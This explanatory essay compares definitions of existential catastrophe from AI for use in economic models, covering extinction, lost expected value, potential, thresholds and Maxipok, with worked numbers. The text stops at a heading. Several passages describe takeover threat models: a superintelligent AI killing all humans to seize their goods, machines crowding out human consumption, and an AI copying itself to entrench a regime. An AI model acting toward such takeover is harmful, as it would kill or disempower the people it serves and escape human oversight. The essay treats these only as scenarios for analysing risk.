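# Defining existential risk from AI precisely enough for economic analysis

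## What an economic analysis needs from a definition

An existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that causes humanity's premature extinction or a comparably large, lasting loss of the value of its future. Commonly cited possible sources include nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Philosophers developed the concept, largely to argue that reducing such risks should rank among humanity's top priorities. Economists later took it up to study how fast AI should advance if progress brings both higher incomes and some chance of catastrophe, and how much a society should spend on lowering that chance. To answer these questions, they need to model the catastrophe as a variable with a probability, a date and a size.

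The concept of existential risk does not come in the form an economic analysis needs. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses this definition alongside several alternatives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones instead uses "existential risk" for an event in which everyone dies and utility, the economist's measure of how well off people are, falls to zero.

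Ord's catastrophe and Jones's are different events, and either can happen without the other. Suppose a dictatorship uses AI to take permanent control of the world, and eight billion people live on in misery. Ord's catastrophe has happened, because humanity's potential is gone, but Jones's has not, because people are still alive and consuming. Now suppose every human dies, but sentient machines replace them and live well for a billion years. Jones has no term for the machines, so in his model this is the end of the world. Greaves argues that such a replacement need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Using a probability from one literature in a model from the other may therefore attach it to the wrong event.

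### How the two literatures met

In philosophy, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* first defined existential risk in 2002, based on whether humanity could recover. The definition excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Ord restated the idea in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, considers four risks: asteroid impacts, a runaway chain reaction in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism. AI is not among them. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, describes Posner's claim that a simple framework based on cost-benefit analysis can assess all four. The method is easier to see with a smaller disaster, such as a tsunami. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner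 (2006) estimated that sirens and better emergency services around the Indian Ocean would probably have cost less than the expected losses from tsunamis. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would probably cost more than it was worth, because the yearly cost has to be compared with the yearly expected loss, not the total loss.

Few economists applied this to AI. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, cited a 2020 survey that found the risk of an AI-induced existential catastrophe had received "little direct attention" in economics. Naudé still called that risk science fiction, though he wanted economists to join the discussion. According to a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), one reason for the neglect is that the standard tools suit marginal changes and outcomes within a familiar range, so they don't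 suit extinction.

In April 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, responded to a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection probably favours AI systems over humans and put the probability of doom above 80 per cent. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Cowen pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models and asked for one in this case. He repeated the request the next month on the podcast EconTalk, in a passage transcribed in the forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*. He said that after some twenty years of discussion "there isn't a single model done." He wanted a "mathematical model of this process of how the world is supposed to end", something like the models of Covid or climate change, whose assumptions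 people can dispute and then test against data.

Taken literally, that claim was too strong. Jones cites a 2020 growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which existential risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on mitigation, and a commenter under the forum post pointed to a probabilistic model by Joe Carlsmith. But the risk in Aschenbrenner's model is not specific to AI, and Carlsmith's model doesn't include an economy. Another commenter objected that the technology is so uncertain that using mathematics would only be a pretence of knowledge. That is a fair objection to forecasts, but a weaker one to a model meant to show which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

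Jones presented his model at the webinar series Markus' Academy (2023) on 26 May, the same month as the podcast. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model profit-maximising firms that use AI to automate production, including the production of more AI. Machines that divert output towards making machines can then displace the ones that serve consumers. Unless the AI systems are perfectly transparent, the only stable competitive equilibrium pushes consumption down to "catastrophic levels". Cowen responded to this model in October in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), writing "We finally have a model of some of these claims" and suggesting several assumptions to relax.

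The blog post *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* gives a more direct reply. It uses a textbook exchange economy, in which consumers trade fixed endowments of goods, but one consumer is a superintelligent AI that may kill all the others and take their goods before trading begins. There is always an equilibrium in which the AI does so, and no other equilibrium leaves it better off. As the post acknowledges, this result follows almost immediately from the set-up. Nobody produces anything, so living humans have nothing to offer the AI beyond what it can seize. The post also leaves open whether an AI could in fact kill everyone.

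The models offered in response to Cowen therefore define catastrophe differently. For Ely and Szentes, it is a collapse of consumption, which some people might survive. In the exchange economy, every human is dead and the one remaining consumer has very high utility. In Jones's model, everyone dies and utility is zero. Ely and Szentes derive the catastrophe from the behaviour of firms and machines, which is close to what Cowen had asked for, whereas Jones takes the yearly risk as given, using values he calls "completely made up", and asks what a planner should do about it.

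### The economist's vocabulary

*Expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of eight million lives. Expected values can mislead when the stakes have no limit. Naudé illustrates this with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger asks for the $10 in your wallet and promises to return with $1 million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that he keeps his word, the offer has an expected value of $100 and you should apparently pay. (Naudé prints the chance as 0.0001 per cent, which would make the offer worth only $1.) A definition of catastrophe that includes the loss of trillions of possible future people creates the same problem, because almost any probability then yields an enormous expected loss.

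*Utility* usually rises more slowly than income, and *risk aversion* measures how much more slowly. If someone who consumes $40,000 a year can toss a coin to double or halve that amount, the expected value is $50,000. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, the person is indifferent between tossing and declining. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, a common assumption, the toss is worth only as much as a guaranteed $32,000, so the person declines. At any coefficient above 1, utility also has a ceiling, so unlimited wealth adds a finite amount of utility, while death takes away all of it. Jones sets the utility of death at zero. This choice of scale is arbitrary, but it means that a life worse than death must have negative utility, and a model with only two states, alive and dead, cannot represent such a life.

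*Discounting* converts future gains and losses into present ones. A gain of $100 a century from now is worth about $5 today at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, and about $37 at 1 per cent. At 3 per cent, the first hundred years account for 95 per cent of the present value of a constant, endless stream of benefits. An economist who uses that rate can therefore accept Ord's definition and still conclude that the long term hardly matters.

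A *hazard rate* is the probability per unit of time that the disaster occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. A constant hazard of 1 per cent a year gives a 63 per cent chance of disaster over a century, rather than 100 per cent, because each year's risk applies only if the disaster has not already happened. A 10 per cent chance of disaster is equivalent to a constant hazard of about 0.1 per cent a year if the period is a hundred years, or about 1 per cent a year if it is ten.

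The *value of a statistical life* is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 in wages to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones uses roughly that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 per year of life. The figure applies only to small risks, since hardly anyone could pay $10 million to escape certain death. It also leaves out people who have not been born, because they cannot pay.

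### Six questions

Each of these tools needs an input that a phrase like "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" does not supply. The following checklist is original to this reference and is not a standard in either literature.

1. Which outcomes count? Extinction is the easiest to write down. Disempowerment, in which humans survive but lastingly lose the ability to steer their own future, leaves survivors, and their utility needs a number too.

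2. How bad must the outcome be and how long must it last, against what baseline? Imagine that AI freezes living standards at today's level for ever. Compared with today, nobody has lost anything. Compared with a future of 2 per cent annual growth, people a century from now have about a seventh of what they would have had.

3. What makes AI the cause? If a terrorist uses an AI system to design a virus, the deaths could go under AI or under pandemics, and a careless analyst will count them twice. The overlap matters even without double counting. The American Economic Association, summarising work by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, explains that each potential catastrophe is a background risk that affects which other risks are worth taking, so governments should consider them all together.

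4. By when? Humanity will die out eventually, if only, as Greaves notes, because of the heat death of the universe. The probability of extinction with no date attached is therefore 100 per cent. Every useful figure has a deadline, and without one it cannot become a hazard rate.

5. How does the analyst value the loss? The narrow answer counts only what people alive now would pay to avoid it. The essay *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* takes that line for public budgets, and makes room for the far future only so far as present people are willing to pay for it, for instance by funding refuges that would help civilisation recover. A broader answer counts the people who would never be born.

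6. How is the probability stated? It may express one person's judgement on the available evidence or an objective chance, and it may be conditional on something, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI. In a later paper on how much to spend against the risk, Jones reports that experts' mean estimates exceeded 10 per cent, "depending on the exact question". The Australian Treasury's lecture warns that the relevant probabilities may defy estimation in the ordinary actuarial sense, but would keep cost-benefit analysis anyway, as a disciplined way to reckon with the scale of the loss.

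### Vague or ambiguous

An answer to any of the six can go wrong by being vague or ambiguous, and the concept of "existential catastrophe" is both. A concept is vague when its meaning is clear enough but its borderline cases are not, like "tall", and ambiguous when it has several meanings, like "bank".

Under Greaves's preferred approach, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. The definition is vague about how large the fraction must be. She suggests 90 per cent but says 50 would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the concept itself is similarly vague.

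Ambiguity is harder to notice when everyone uses the same words. The forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* lists distinctions that people often overlook, including those between existential catastrophe and extinction, and between existential risk and global catastrophic risk. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, issued a one-sentence warning that listed "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though most pandemics and nuclear wars would leave survivors. In *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, Cowen named the word "extinction" as the statement's first problem.

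Some invented probabilities show how the two faults differ.

| Outcome this century | Probability | Every human dead | At least 50% of future value lost | At least 90% of future value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All humans die, nothing replaces them | 2% | yes | yes | yes |
| All humans die, sentient successors live equally well | 1% | yes | no | no |
| Permanent dictatorship, 60% of future value lost | 3% | no | yes | no |
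| Existential risk | | 3% | 5% | 2% |

The last two columns differ only in the cut-off, but the risk falls from 5 to 2 per cent. An analyst can address this vagueness by stating a cut-off, then repeating the analysis with a different one to see whether the conclusion holds.

No cut-off will reconcile the "every human dead" column with the other two. If the dictatorship had a probability of 1 per cent, the first two totals would both be 3 per cent but would still describe different events. A policy that ruled out the dictatorship would then cut one total by a third and leave the other unchanged. An analyst can resolve the ambiguity by choosing one meaning, or by giving each outcome its own probability and loss. Averaging the estimates of two forecasters who have different events in mind does not give the probability of either event.

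## Choosing which outcomes count: extinction, lost potential or lost expected value

"Existential catastrophe" has four main candidate meanings: extinction, a loss of value judged with hindsight, a loss of expected value, and a loss of potential. Greaves proposes wordings for each and looks for counterexamples. She favours expected value, though she admits that her arguments are not conclusive. She cares most that people make clear which definition they are using.

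### Extinction

The simplest outcome to count is human extinction. It requires no view about what makes a future good, and almost everyone understands it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, recommend the term "extinction risk" wherever it is adequate, because "existential risk" is jargon.

Taken literally, this definition has two faults. It includes extinction at any time, but humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, so only an early extinction can be a catastrophe. It also puts too much weight on the species. If our descendants evolved into a new species, Homo sapiens would be extinct, but nothing bad need have happened.

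Replacing "the human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" would make a move to equally good settlements on other planets count as a catastrophe. Ignoring location doesn't work either, since the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for the end of ours. Greaves settles on "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Ord also uses "humanity" broadly. The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes him as saying that the word "is not supposed to exclude considerations of the value of the environment, other animals".

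The improved wording still leaves out every disaster with survivors. A nuclear war or a pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction more likely.

Counting only extinction can also put the catastrophe at the wrong date. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Under an extinction-only definition, the catastrophe is the eruption, although the worst of the damage came with the takeover. If an economic model dates the loss to an eruption 3,000 years after the takeover, a discount rate of 1 per cent a year shrinks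 it to about a ten-trillionth of its size, and preventing the takeover looks almost worthless.

Greaves therefore keeps extinction as the benchmark and counts any event that is about as bad or worse. This works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad. She assumes this for simplicity, though some theories of population ethics imply otherwise.

### Loss judged with hindsight

One definition considers the value actually lost. It says an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of the value of the future of humanity". Greaves defines this value as the amount that would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. It does not include pleasures enjoyed by aliens we never meet, because those would continue without us.

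On this ex post definition, people who live through a catastrophe may be unable to tell whether it is existential. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and seems certain to last. If it falls after twenty years, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe. People can still talk sensibly about risk beforehand, because a takeover with a 99 per cent chance of being permanent has roughly a 99 per cent chance of being an existential catastrophe.

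The definition can also count an ordinary good deed as an existential catastrophe. Suppose you help somebody across the road, and the small delay changes who meets whom and which children are born. A century later, someone who would not otherwise have existed sets up a permanent dictatorship, and most of the future's value is lost. Your good deed caused that loss, so it meets the definition. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange", but she doesn't think it refutes the definition. Nobody could have foreseen the result, and leaving the person at the kerb was just as likely to end in disaster.

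One fix is to count only the harm that is part of the event itself, such as the deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami, but this would exclude extinction too, because most of what extinction destroys lies in the centuries that would have followed. A better fix is to require that the loss be a predictable result of the event. But if predictability matters, it is more natural to define the catastrophe by the loss of expected value.

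The ex post definition works well for simulations, which produce complete futures, each with a known value. A modeller can count the futures that fall below a cut-off without working out which event caused the low value. The definition is less useful for deciding whether a particular event, such as the launch of an AI system, would be a catastrophe.

### Loss of expected value

The ex ante version replaces "value" with "expected value". Greaves makes it precise with an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

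E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

V is the value of each way the world could go, and p is the probability that a particular evaluator gives each of them at a particular time. E[V, p] is the resulting expected value. C is the event under examination, and X is humanity's immediate and painless extinction. p_C and p_X are the evaluator's probabilities on the supposition that C happens and that X happens, respectively. The left-hand side is therefore the expected value that C destroys, and the bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would destroy. The threshold α is the fraction of the loss from extinction that the loss from C must exceed.

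Greaves illustrates the need for expected value with the case *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, in which a global regime has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out. Suppose the future is worth 100 in expectation before the takeover and would be worth 0 after extinction. The takeover leaves a 1 per cent chance of regaining a future worth 100 and a 99 per cent chance of a future worth 2. Expected value falls to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98. The loss is 97.02, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe even if α is 0.9.

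A milder regime that left a future worth 40 would destroy 60 per cent of the value, like the dictatorship in the previous section's table, and would count at α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.9. The wording of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition has varied on this threshold. *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, a blog post about their report, quotes the definition as the loss of "most expected value", which puts the threshold at one half. The report now has "a large fraction", which leaves the threshold open.

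Both sides of the inequality are differences, so it doesn't matter where the scale of value has its zero. If aliens elsewhere enjoy lives worth 500 whatever happens to us, the milder regime reduces the total from 600 to 540, and extinction would reduce it to 500. The regime's loss is still 60 out of the 100 that extinction would destroy. Cotton-Barratt and Ord write only of a fraction "of expected value", without specifying that this means the value of humanity's future. Taken literally, their wording would make the regime's loss 10 per cent of the total, and extinction's only a sixth.

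The inequality works only if humanity's future has positive expected value. If that value were −20 and α were 0.9, the right-hand side would be −18. An event that changed nothing would have a left-hand side of zero, which is greater than −18, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. An analyst whose model includes many futures worse than extinction should check that the expected value is positive before using the formula.

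A high threshold also excludes some terrible events. A war that killed a billion people but allowed a full recovery might reduce the value of the whole future from 100 to 99. *Endgame Philosophy*, a critical essay on Bostrom's 2002 paper, calls his bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" because it excludes mass suffering that humanity survives. Bostrom had already written that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable. A commenter on the forum post *Is existential risk a useless category?* similarly argued that a difference can be negligible compared with utopia without being negligible in absolute terms. A cost-benefit analysis needs to include the probability and loss of such a war, whether or not it is classed as existential.

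### Causing a catastrophe and revealing one

The inequality requires a rule for getting from p to p_C, and the obvious rule gives a questionable answer in a case that Greaves calls *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime in their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows this until the public later finds out. Intuitively, the catastrophe occurred at the takeover, before the public learned that the regime was permanent.

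Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the discovery the public thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the regime is permanent. The future is worth 100 if the regime can fall and 2 if it can't, so its expected value is 90.2. *Conditioning* on the discovery means keeping only the possible worlds in which it happens and scaling up their probabilities so that they add up to 1. The regime is permanent in practically all of those worlds, so expected value falls to about 2. The loss is about 98 per cent, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

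*Counterfactual imaging* instead means working out what would happen if the public came across compelling evidence, while holding fixed whatever the evidence does not cause. The probability of each world without the evidence moves to the worlds that would have resulted if the evidence had turned up. For worlds with a permanent regime, it moves to other worlds with a permanent regime, and for worlds with a vulnerable regime, it moves to worlds where the regime is just as vulnerable and the evidence is misleading. The probability of permanence stays at 10 per cent and expected value at 90.2, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. Greaves prefers this answer.

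The two methods also give different answers in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which taking only one of two boxes is strong evidence that a predictor has already put a fortune in it, but doesn't cause the money to be there. Economists will recognise this as the difference between a correlation and a causal effect. Suppose forecasters say they would double their estimate of existential risk if a laboratory published a certain worrying test result. This doesn't mean suppressing the result would make anyone safer. Greaves notes, however, that conditioning need not lead to bad spending decisions in *Secret lock-in*, because anything that made the bad news less likely would plausibly make reassuring news less likely too.

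Greaves uses *evidential* probabilities, meaning those that a given body of evidence supports. Tracking how these change after an event can miss a catastrophe. If everyone dies, nobody is left to revise a forecast, and if a regime hides its permanence forever, the public's evidence never reflects the loss.

Evidential probabilities also make it hard to assess past events. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. By 2023 the evidence already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened changes nothing, and no loss appears in the inequality. One answer is to judge the event by the evidence available before it happened. An analyst can do the same by using probabilities from a fixed date before the earliest event the model assesses.

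Objective chances avoid the problem, because the chance that a regime will last can be close to 1 whether or not anyone knows it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. An existential catastrophe then occurs between two dates if expected value, calculated with the chances at each date, falls by a large enough fraction. (In the working paper, Greaves's formula for this version dates the extinction term at the later time, though her explanation dates it at the earlier one, which is what the comparison needs.)

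Deciding which chances to use is difficult. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the future that actually happens always had a chance of 1, and no event changes the chances. The chances must therefore come from a higher-level theory, such as the understanding of politics behind John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". Different theories may give different chances, and it isn't clear why one should be preferred. Greaves chooses evidential probabilities mainly to avoid this complication, but she considers the choice a close one.

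### Loss of potential

Most of the literature defines existential risk in terms of potential rather than expected value. In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 version, which Greaves quotes, covers premature extinction and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord's shorter definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, doesn't list extinction separately because extinction destroys that potential too.

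Torres (2015) points out in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that Bostrom defined the term in more than one way. Besides the sentence about potential, he used a grid that classifies risks by scope and intensity. Existential risks are "transgenerational" in scope, meaning they affect every generation that could come to exist, and "terminal" in intensity. A reader who started from the grid could easily conclude that Bostrom meant only extinction, because "terminal" is an odd description of a dictatorship under which billions of people go on living.

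Which outcomes count as lost potential depends on what "potential" means. It could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. On this reading, *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch* is not a catastrophe. Expected value has fallen from 100 to 2.98, but the best possible future is unchanged, because an escape would restore everything that humanity could have achieved before. This reading may even imply that nothing is a catastrophe, since almost nothing is strictly impossible. Greaves notes that a quantum fluctuation could in principle bring humanity back after extinction, down to the last atom.

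Ord also considers defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course. Greaves rejects this definition because many of the scenarios that worry people are disastrous precisely because humanity would not follow that course. If everyone under the dictatorship, including the dictator, acted as well as possible, they would reform the regime and the future might again be worth 100.

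Another definition treats existential risk as a reduction in the number of options available. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* attributed this idea to the AI researcher Daniel Dewey. The commenter suspected that any objective count of options would end up measuring physical quantities such as particles or energy, which have little to do with how well anyone lives.

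A measure of potential captures what is wrong with the dictatorship only if it falls when probability moves from very good futures to very bad ones, as expected value does. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is equivalent to expected value, and that the latter term is less confusing. Economists have a further reason to use expected value, because they can put it straight into a model. They would first have to translate "potential", and under one plausible translation the dictatorship counts as harmless.

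### How long the loss must last

Both Bostrom and Ord require a permanent loss, but the inequality does not. Greaves shows the difference with a deliberately unrealistic case, *Short-lived astronomical suffering*. In the twenty-first century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people whose lives consist entirely of torture. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and everything returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, the total loss equals the loss from extinction, so the episode counts as an existential catastrophe under the inequality.

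Greaves suggests excluding such cases, because the realistic ones all involve futures that stay worse. Her preferred definition is therefore an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". This definition uses evidential probabilities and counterfactual imaging, with immediate painless extinction as the reference point.

A loss is permanent in the relevant sense if, at every later date, the future that remains is worth less than it would otherwise have been. This excludes losses that are permanent only in the sense that the victims' suffering will always have happened. Suppose the years before 2200 would normally have been worth 5 and the years after it 95. The sadist reduces the first figure to −95, which cuts the total from 100 to 0. Someone living in 2200 still has the same 95 to look forward to, so the loss is not permanent. Extinction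 is a permanent loss because it would leave nothing to look forward to at any later date.

This condition affects which events are called existential, but it does not affect how much a society should spend to prevent them. The sadist's victims suffer as much under either definition, and an economist who discounts the future would give their suffering more weight than an equal loss spread over later centuries.

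The expected-value definition also handles recovery better than Bostrom's. If humanity escapes from a dictatorship that it had only a slight chance of escaping, Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it odd to say that the takeover permanently destroyed humanity's potential. Under their definition, the takeover was an existential catastrophe and the escape was an *existential eucatastrophe*, an event after which expected value is much higher than before. In the example above, the escape would raise expected value from 2.98 to 100.

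They add that if the hope of escape disappears instead, humanity suffers a second existential catastrophe, because it loses most of its remaining expected value. Whether it loses that much depends on what life under the regime is worth. With the figures above, losing the hope of escape reduces expected value from 2.98 to 2, a loss of about a third, which is too small to count as an existential catastrophe even at α = 0.5. If life under the regime were worth nothing, expected value would fall from 1 to 0 and the event would count, even though it destroyed only one hundredth of what humanity had before the takeover. Existential catastrophes can therefore differ enormously in size, and a model that assigns the same loss to all of them will get some wrong.

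### When missing a superb future counts

The most awkward consequence of defining catastrophe by expected value is that a future in which nothing goes wrong can count as a catastrophe. Greaves describes a simple model with two outcomes, one far better than the other and both far better than extinction. If each has a substantial probability, the better one counts as a eucatastrophe and the worse one as a catastrophe.

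Suppose, for example, that there is a 50 per cent chance that AI leads to a superb future worth 1,000, and that otherwise life goes on much as it does today, in a future worth 10. The expected value is 505. If AI disappoints, expected value falls to 10, a loss of 98 per cent. This is an existential catastrophe at any threshold that Greaves suggests, though nobody has died, lost their freedom or become poorer. An economist who put the resulting 50 per cent "existential risk" into Jones's model, where the bad event kills everyone, would reach absurd conclusions about how much growth to give up.

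Missing the superb future can count as a catastrophe even when that future is unlikely. With these values, it counts at α = 0.5 once the superb future's probability exceeds about 1 per cent, and at α = 0.9 once that probability exceeds about 9 per cent. People who become more hopeful about AI will therefore count more possible futures as catastrophes, without becoming more pessimistic about the harm AI might do.

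Measuring the loss against the best possible future makes this worse. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition compares outcomes with the most optimistic potential, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects that even if humanity survives, its future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. If he is right, a definition like Bostrom's will classify most ways of surviving as existential catastrophes.

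Critics of the field object to the values behind this comparison. *Democratising Risk* describes a "techno-utopian" approach in which failing to realise humanity's potential value is an existential catastrophe, and argues that definitions based on expected value are just more abstract versions of the same idea. In a comment on *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Torres described a later paper as a critique of the "radical utopianism and valuation of imaginary lives" behind the most prominent notion of existential risk. One can accept much of this criticism without rejecting the whole approach. The numbers above show that if the baseline includes a very optimistic view of what technology could achieve, that view determines what counts as a catastrophe today.

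The table below measures the same outcomes against three baselines, assuming that extinction, the dictatorship and the good AI future are too unlikely to change the expected value of 505.

| Outcome | Value | Loss against expected future (505) | Loss against life as today (10) | Loss against best future (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Permanent dictatorship | 2 | 99.6% | 80% | 99.8% |
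| Life as today | 10 | 98% | 0% | 99% |
| Good AI future | 400 | 21% | none | 60% |

One repair is to count only events as catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it unnatural to call something that never happened a catastrophe. If a planet could have produced life but didn't, they would rather call that a missed eucatastrophe. Greaves likewise suggests that humanity never settling space need not count as an event. But this requirement treats equal losses differently. If a government bans the technology that would have produced the superb future, the ban counts as an event, even though it has the same effect on expected value as failing to invent the technology.

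Another repair is to use life today as the baseline. The disappointing future then involves no loss, while extinction loses everything. The dictatorship also counts at α = 0.5, but not at α = 0.9. But this repair ignores real opportunities. If AI were almost certain to produce the superb future and somebody sabotaged it, the baseline would leave out a loss of nearly 990.

An analyst could also require that somebody end up worse off than they are now. This requirement excludes the disappointing future, and it includes extinction because the people alive at the time die. However, it also excludes a permanent dictatorship that treats everyone well at first and oppresses only later generations, who were never better off.

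Finally, the analyst can list the outcomes in descriptive terms, such as premature extinction, permanent global dictatorship and irreversible collapse to subsistence. Greaves calls this "going descriptive". The list reflects its author's views about which dangers matter, so someone with different views may find it too narrow. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* reports a concern that people use "existential catastrophe" both as a value judgement and as a description of events. A list prevents this confusion and lets forecasters estimate the probability of each event without first agreeing on how bad it would be.

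For most economic models, the list is the best fix. A modeller can still give the disappointing future its own probability and value, and estimate the value of pursuing the superb one, without adding the chance of disappointment to the chance that everyone dies.

### Are outcomes all-or-nothing?

Every revised definition so far treats existential catastrophe as a yes-or-no category. Some philosophers think this is misleading. Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi at the research organisation Forethought, argues against the rule on the grounds that outcomes without a catastrophe can differ greatly in value.

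In their main example, advanced bioweapons create a 1 per cent risk that terrorists will wipe out humanity this century. A strong world government would eliminate the risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all future times. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet following Maxipok would mean creating it.

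MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects with a formula:

Change in expected value = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript x marks the action under consideration and b marks the baseline, in which people waste the time or money instead. A catastrophe has a value of zero. The first term, the *existential impact*, comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. For the world government it is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The second term, the *trajectory impact*, comes from making a surviving future better or worse. Here it is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so the total is −4. The government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent.

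Maxipok would still be a good guide if the second term were always small. With some modest further assumptions, this would follow from a claim that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. It holds that possible futures cluster around two values, one near zero and one very high, and that nothing we do can put the future anywhere else. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

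One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it.

Another argument is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would approach. This requires a limit low enough for most of them to get near it, but high enough that we have not already reached it. Bad outcomes also seem to have no matching limit. A world full of suffering can apparently always become worse by growing, so bad futures could still vary widely in value.

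The best uses of resources might also be thousands of times better than ordinary ones, so that every future that fails to adopt them is close to worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next, which suggests that the best experiences may be far better than the rest. But perceptions of light, sound and weight grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus. Even if the best uses are vastly better, different groups might control different shares of resources. A future in which 30 per cent of resources went to the best uses would have about 30 per cent of the maximum value, which is in neither cluster.

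A defender of Maxipok can also argue that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects, because the effects of everything else fade with time. But MacAskill and Assadi think that values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. An advanced AI could, for example, enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking its goals against stored backups. The case against Maxipok relies heavily on this judgement about technology that does not yet exist.

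One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the argument, objected that Maxipok is a heuristic, so a single failure does not refute it, and that it should be judged by whether it gives better advice than the alternatives. The same commenter proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most changes that could permanently move us away from the best futures would leave less than 10 per cent of the value. Such changes would count as existential catastrophes at α = 0.9. The world government, with its loss of 5 per cent, would be an exception.

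Another reader argued that dividing resources could support Dichotomy. If a vast number of groups each controlled a small territory, their differences would average out, and most surviving futures would have a similar total value. MacAskill and Assadi's argument is stronger if only a few groups share the resources.

These replies may justify Maxipok as advice to a philanthropist choosing a cause, but they give an economist comparing policies much less reason to use it. The economist usually has a specific proposal and can estimate both terms of the formula. The yes-or-no category is more useful in negotiations. Another reply is that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

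## Deciding hard cases that AI raises: disempowerment, successors and slow decline

An analyst who replaces "existential catastrophe" with a list of outcomes still has to decide what belongs on the list. AI makes this difficult because humans may live on in comfort without controlling their future, or machines may replace them. A slow decline may also have no clear date, and AI may be only one of its causes.

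### Survival without control

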